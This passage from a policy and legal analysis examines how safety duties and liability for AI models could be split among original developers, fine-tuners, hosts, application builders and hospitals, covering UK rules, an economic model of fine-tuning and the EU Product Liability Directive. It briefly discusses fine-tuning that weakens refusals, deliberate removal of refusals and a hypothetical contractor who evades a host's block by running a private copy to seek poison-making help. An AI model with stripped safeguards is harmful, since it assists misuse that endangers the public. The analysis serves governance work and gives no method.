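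The UK can also regulate important suppliers directly. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must assess itself every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect all the major suppliers of foundation models to become candidates for designation once financial firms depend on them.

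Financial firms can get good terms partly because every supplier to the sector faces the same demands. A single hospital has much less power to make an AI laboratory share confidential test results. A law that names a lead party should therefore also require the others to cooperate, because otherwise the lead party will take the blame for problems it could not have discovered.

Lawmakers could also regulate companies instead of models. The rules might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, and cover every model it trains, including those it uses only internally. Williams and colleagues briefly mention the related idea of assigning responsibility to whoever has economic authority over development or deployment. A parent company then couldn't avoid the rules by giving the risky work to a subsidiary. California already does part of this by counting affiliates'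 revenue and requiring large developers to report on risks from internal use.

Company-based rules work well within a corporate group, but they don't divide duties between independent companies. Cursor and Moonshot had different owners, so the law would still have to specify which of them should test Composer 2. A spending threshold would also exclude a two-person firm that removed a powerful model's safeguards.

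### Who ends up paying for a duty

Whichever company has a duty, it may pass the cost on to others. Qian and colleagues provide a useful way to think about this, although they studied competition and subsidies, not safety. Their model has two competing firms that both use one AI provider's fine-tuning service, like the one described earlier. The quality of a firm's product equals the quality of the original model plus the amount of data used for fine-tuning, V. Each firm earns:

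profit = (p − i) × d − f × V − b × V²

Here p is the product's price, d is demand, i is the provider's charge for each use, and f is its charge for each unit of fine-tuning data. The last term is the cost of preparing the data, which rises faster the more data the firm uses. The provider collects both charges and pays a × V² for each firm's computing. Demand depends on the product's price and quality, and on how both compare with the rival's.

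The provider sets its charges first. The firms then choose how much data to use, look at each other's quality and set their prices. The main results concern consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay:

| Policy | Effect on buyers | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| More competition on price | They gain only if costs (a + 2b) are high | The provider's and the firms' profits can each rise or fall |
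| Subsidies for computing | They always gain, but the gain can exceed the public cost only if a + 2b is low | The provider gains; the firms lose if computing is expensive |
| More competition on quality | They always gain | The provider gains; the firms lose |

More price competition can hurt buyers because firms gain less from improving their products and so use less data. The provider responds by making fine-tuning cheaper, but when costs are low, this doesn't make up for the lost quality. These results are based on the paper's formal propositions because some of its policy advice reverses the conditions for price competition and subsidies.

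The results don't show who should be responsible for safety, because the economic model leaves out accidents, misuse and victims, and assumes that more fine-tuning always makes a product better. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken an AI model's refusals. If the economic model included this effect, more competition on quality could give buyers better products while increasing the danger to everyone else.

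But the model becomes more relevant if we add a testing duty. Suppose testing costs €2 per unit of data, and a provider that has to test charges €10 per unit for fine-tuning, keeping €8 after paying for the tests. If the law required the firm to test instead, the provider would charge €8 and the firm would spend €2 on testing, leaving both no better or worse off. If they can test equally well at the same cost, it doesn't matter financially which of them has the duty. If one is better at testing, the law should give it the duty.

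This reasoning doesn't apply to Heron, because its maker gives the weights away and has no charge to adjust. It also doesn't apply to large fixed costs, such as a trial with human participants, which could drive small firms out of business. The economic model can't show that effect because it always has exactly two firms.

### Shared liability and the EU's Product Liability Directive

Several companies can be legally liable for the same harm, and courts have already considered claims against different parties in the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada, a deployer, failed to convince a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In an American case, a court let a claim proceed against Workday, which supplied AI screening software to employers.

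The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), has detailed rules for dividing strict (no-fault) liability for software, including AI. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous rules, so a patient's rights could depend on when the medical assistant first went on sale.

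This is how the directive would probably treat the companies behind that assistant:

| Party | Position | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's maker | Manufacturer of a component | The defect came from the assistant's design or the builder's instructions |
| Firm that made the medical version | Manufacturer of its own version | If it counts as a substantial modifier, that the defect is in a part it didn't affect |
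| Host that runs the model | Possibly a component manufacturer, because the assistant can't work without its service | Its service wasn't defective |
| Application builder | Manufacturer of the assistant, also liable for defective components it built in | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
| Hospital | Normally not liable under the directive, unless it developed the assistant for its own use | Other laws may still apply |

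A company also counts as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name on a product. The buyer that released Heron under its own name in the earlier example would therefore be liable for Heron's defects, even though it is unclear whether that buyer is Heron's provider under the AI Act. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

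Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer under the directive. If product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, a change qualifies when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. The test has no compute threshold, so even brief fine-tuning could qualify.

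Oddly, removing Heron's refusals might not be a substantial modification under this test if Heron's maker predicted in its risk assessment that people would remove them. A firm that sold a version without refusals would probably still be liable as the developer of its own product.

It is also unclear when a modification is outside the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to a modification, and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model. A literal reading could therefore make Heron's maker liable for changes made by strangers. A court might well decide that general permission isn't enough, since the maker doesn't know what the changes will be.

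When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards an injured patient €600,000, and national law assigns half to Heron's maker, 30% to the medical firm and 20% to the application builder. The patient can collect the full €600,000 from the builder. The builder can then recover €300,000 from Heron's maker and €180,000 from the medical firm, leaving it to pay €120,000. If the medical firm is a small company and the builder has agreed not to recover money from it, the builder pays €300,000.

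The directive also lets victims claim from an importer or the manufacturer's EU representative when the manufacturer is outside the EU. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can challenge this. A company's duties under safety law can therefore affect whether it has to pay compensation.

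The directive is much less useful for misuse. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data. In the earlier example, the French records company that was attacked couldn't claim for its losses. The family of the patient who died might be able to, and the attacker's part in the death wouldn't reduce the liability of Osprey's developer. But the family would first have to show that Osprey was defective, and a court would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect an open-weight model to keep its refusals after someone deliberately removes them.

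Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). Germany scheduled its new law to take effect on that date (A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026)), but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes uneven progress elsewhere. Baird (2026) found in September that most countries were staying close to the EU's text. Denmark proposed keeping its own fault-based rules for distributors, but it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

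### What contracts can and cannot shift

Companies can divide the work and the costs by contract. The application builder could pay Heron's maker to run extra tests, require the host to report misuse within a day, or require the medical firm to cover any compensation for harm caused by its fine-tuning.

The European Union's product liability directive forbids contract clauses that limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person. If a model builder's contract makes a medical firm responsible for all harm, an injured patient can still claim compensation from the builder, which then has to recover the money from the medical firm.

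Regulators aren't normally bound by these contracts either, although the AI Act's rule on rebranded high-risk systems, mentioned earlier, is a limited exception. If the Act makes a company the provider of a model, the company can pay someone else to do the testing, but the AI Office can still fine the company if the testing is inadequate. The company may have a contractual right to recover the fine, although some national courts might refuse to enforce it.

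The value of a promise to pay is also limited by the assets of the company that makes it. If a modifier with €300,000 in assets causes a €15 million fine, the provider can recover at most 2% of it. And a contract doesn't bind someone who obtained the weights from a third party and never agreed to any terms.

### Three schemes applied to one model

Suppose Heron's maker publishes the weights, and a small firm fine-tunes the model on medical questions and accidentally weakens its refusals. The firm publishes its version, and a hospital uses it through a hosting company. A contractor at the hospital then uses a staff login to ask for help making a poison. When the host blocks the account, the contractor downloads the medical version and keeps asking on a private computer.

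The table compares three possible laws that would cover Heron despite its low training compute. Under the third, the modifier is the lead party because it made the last change to the model.

| | First developer responsible | Each task goes to the party that can do it most cheaply | Modifier as lead party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Heron's maker tests Heron and likely modifications | The maker tests Heron, the modifier tests the medical version, and the hospital checks how staff use it | The modifier tests the medical version and asks for the maker's results |
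| Who sets the measures? | The maker, through training and licence terms | The maker chooses the training data, the modifier repairs the refusals, the host sets filters and the hospital controls logins | The modifier, with the agreement of the host and hospital |
| Who monitors? | The maker, although it can't see the requests | The host watches requests, and the hospital watches its staff | The host, if its contract with the modifier requires it |
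| Who reports? | The maker, if someone tells it | The host tells the regulator, the maker and the modifier | The modifier, after hearing from the host |
| Main gap | Nobody has to test the actual medical version or watch its use | Nobody is responsible for how the separate measures work together | The modifier may lack money, expertise and influence |

If only the first developer is responsible, Heron's maker might discover in advance that medical fine-tuning can weaken the refusals. It could warn modifiers, but it couldn't make this firm listen, and it couldn't know that the contractor was asking about poison. The host might block the account, but it would have no duty to.

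The scheme that assigns each task to the party that can do it at the lowest cost works best here. The modifier would probably find the weakened refusals before release, and the host would have to look for dangerous requests. Someone would still need to check the whole arrangement, because each party might leave a risk for another to handle. For example, the host might rely on the hospital to watch its staff, while the hospital assumed that the host's filters would catch anything serious. The application builder or the host could do this check, depending on which of them puts the final service together.

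Making the modifier the lead party would give the regulator a clear point of contact and require the modifier to test its own version. But a small modifier may not be able to persuade a large host to share its logs. If the modifier went bankrupt, the medical version would still be available and nobody would be in charge of it.

Once the contractor has a private copy, no company can stop its use under any of the three schemes. The hospital can report the contractor to the police, and the host can give the police its logs. Everything else depends on decisions that Heron's maker and the medical firm made before they published the weights.
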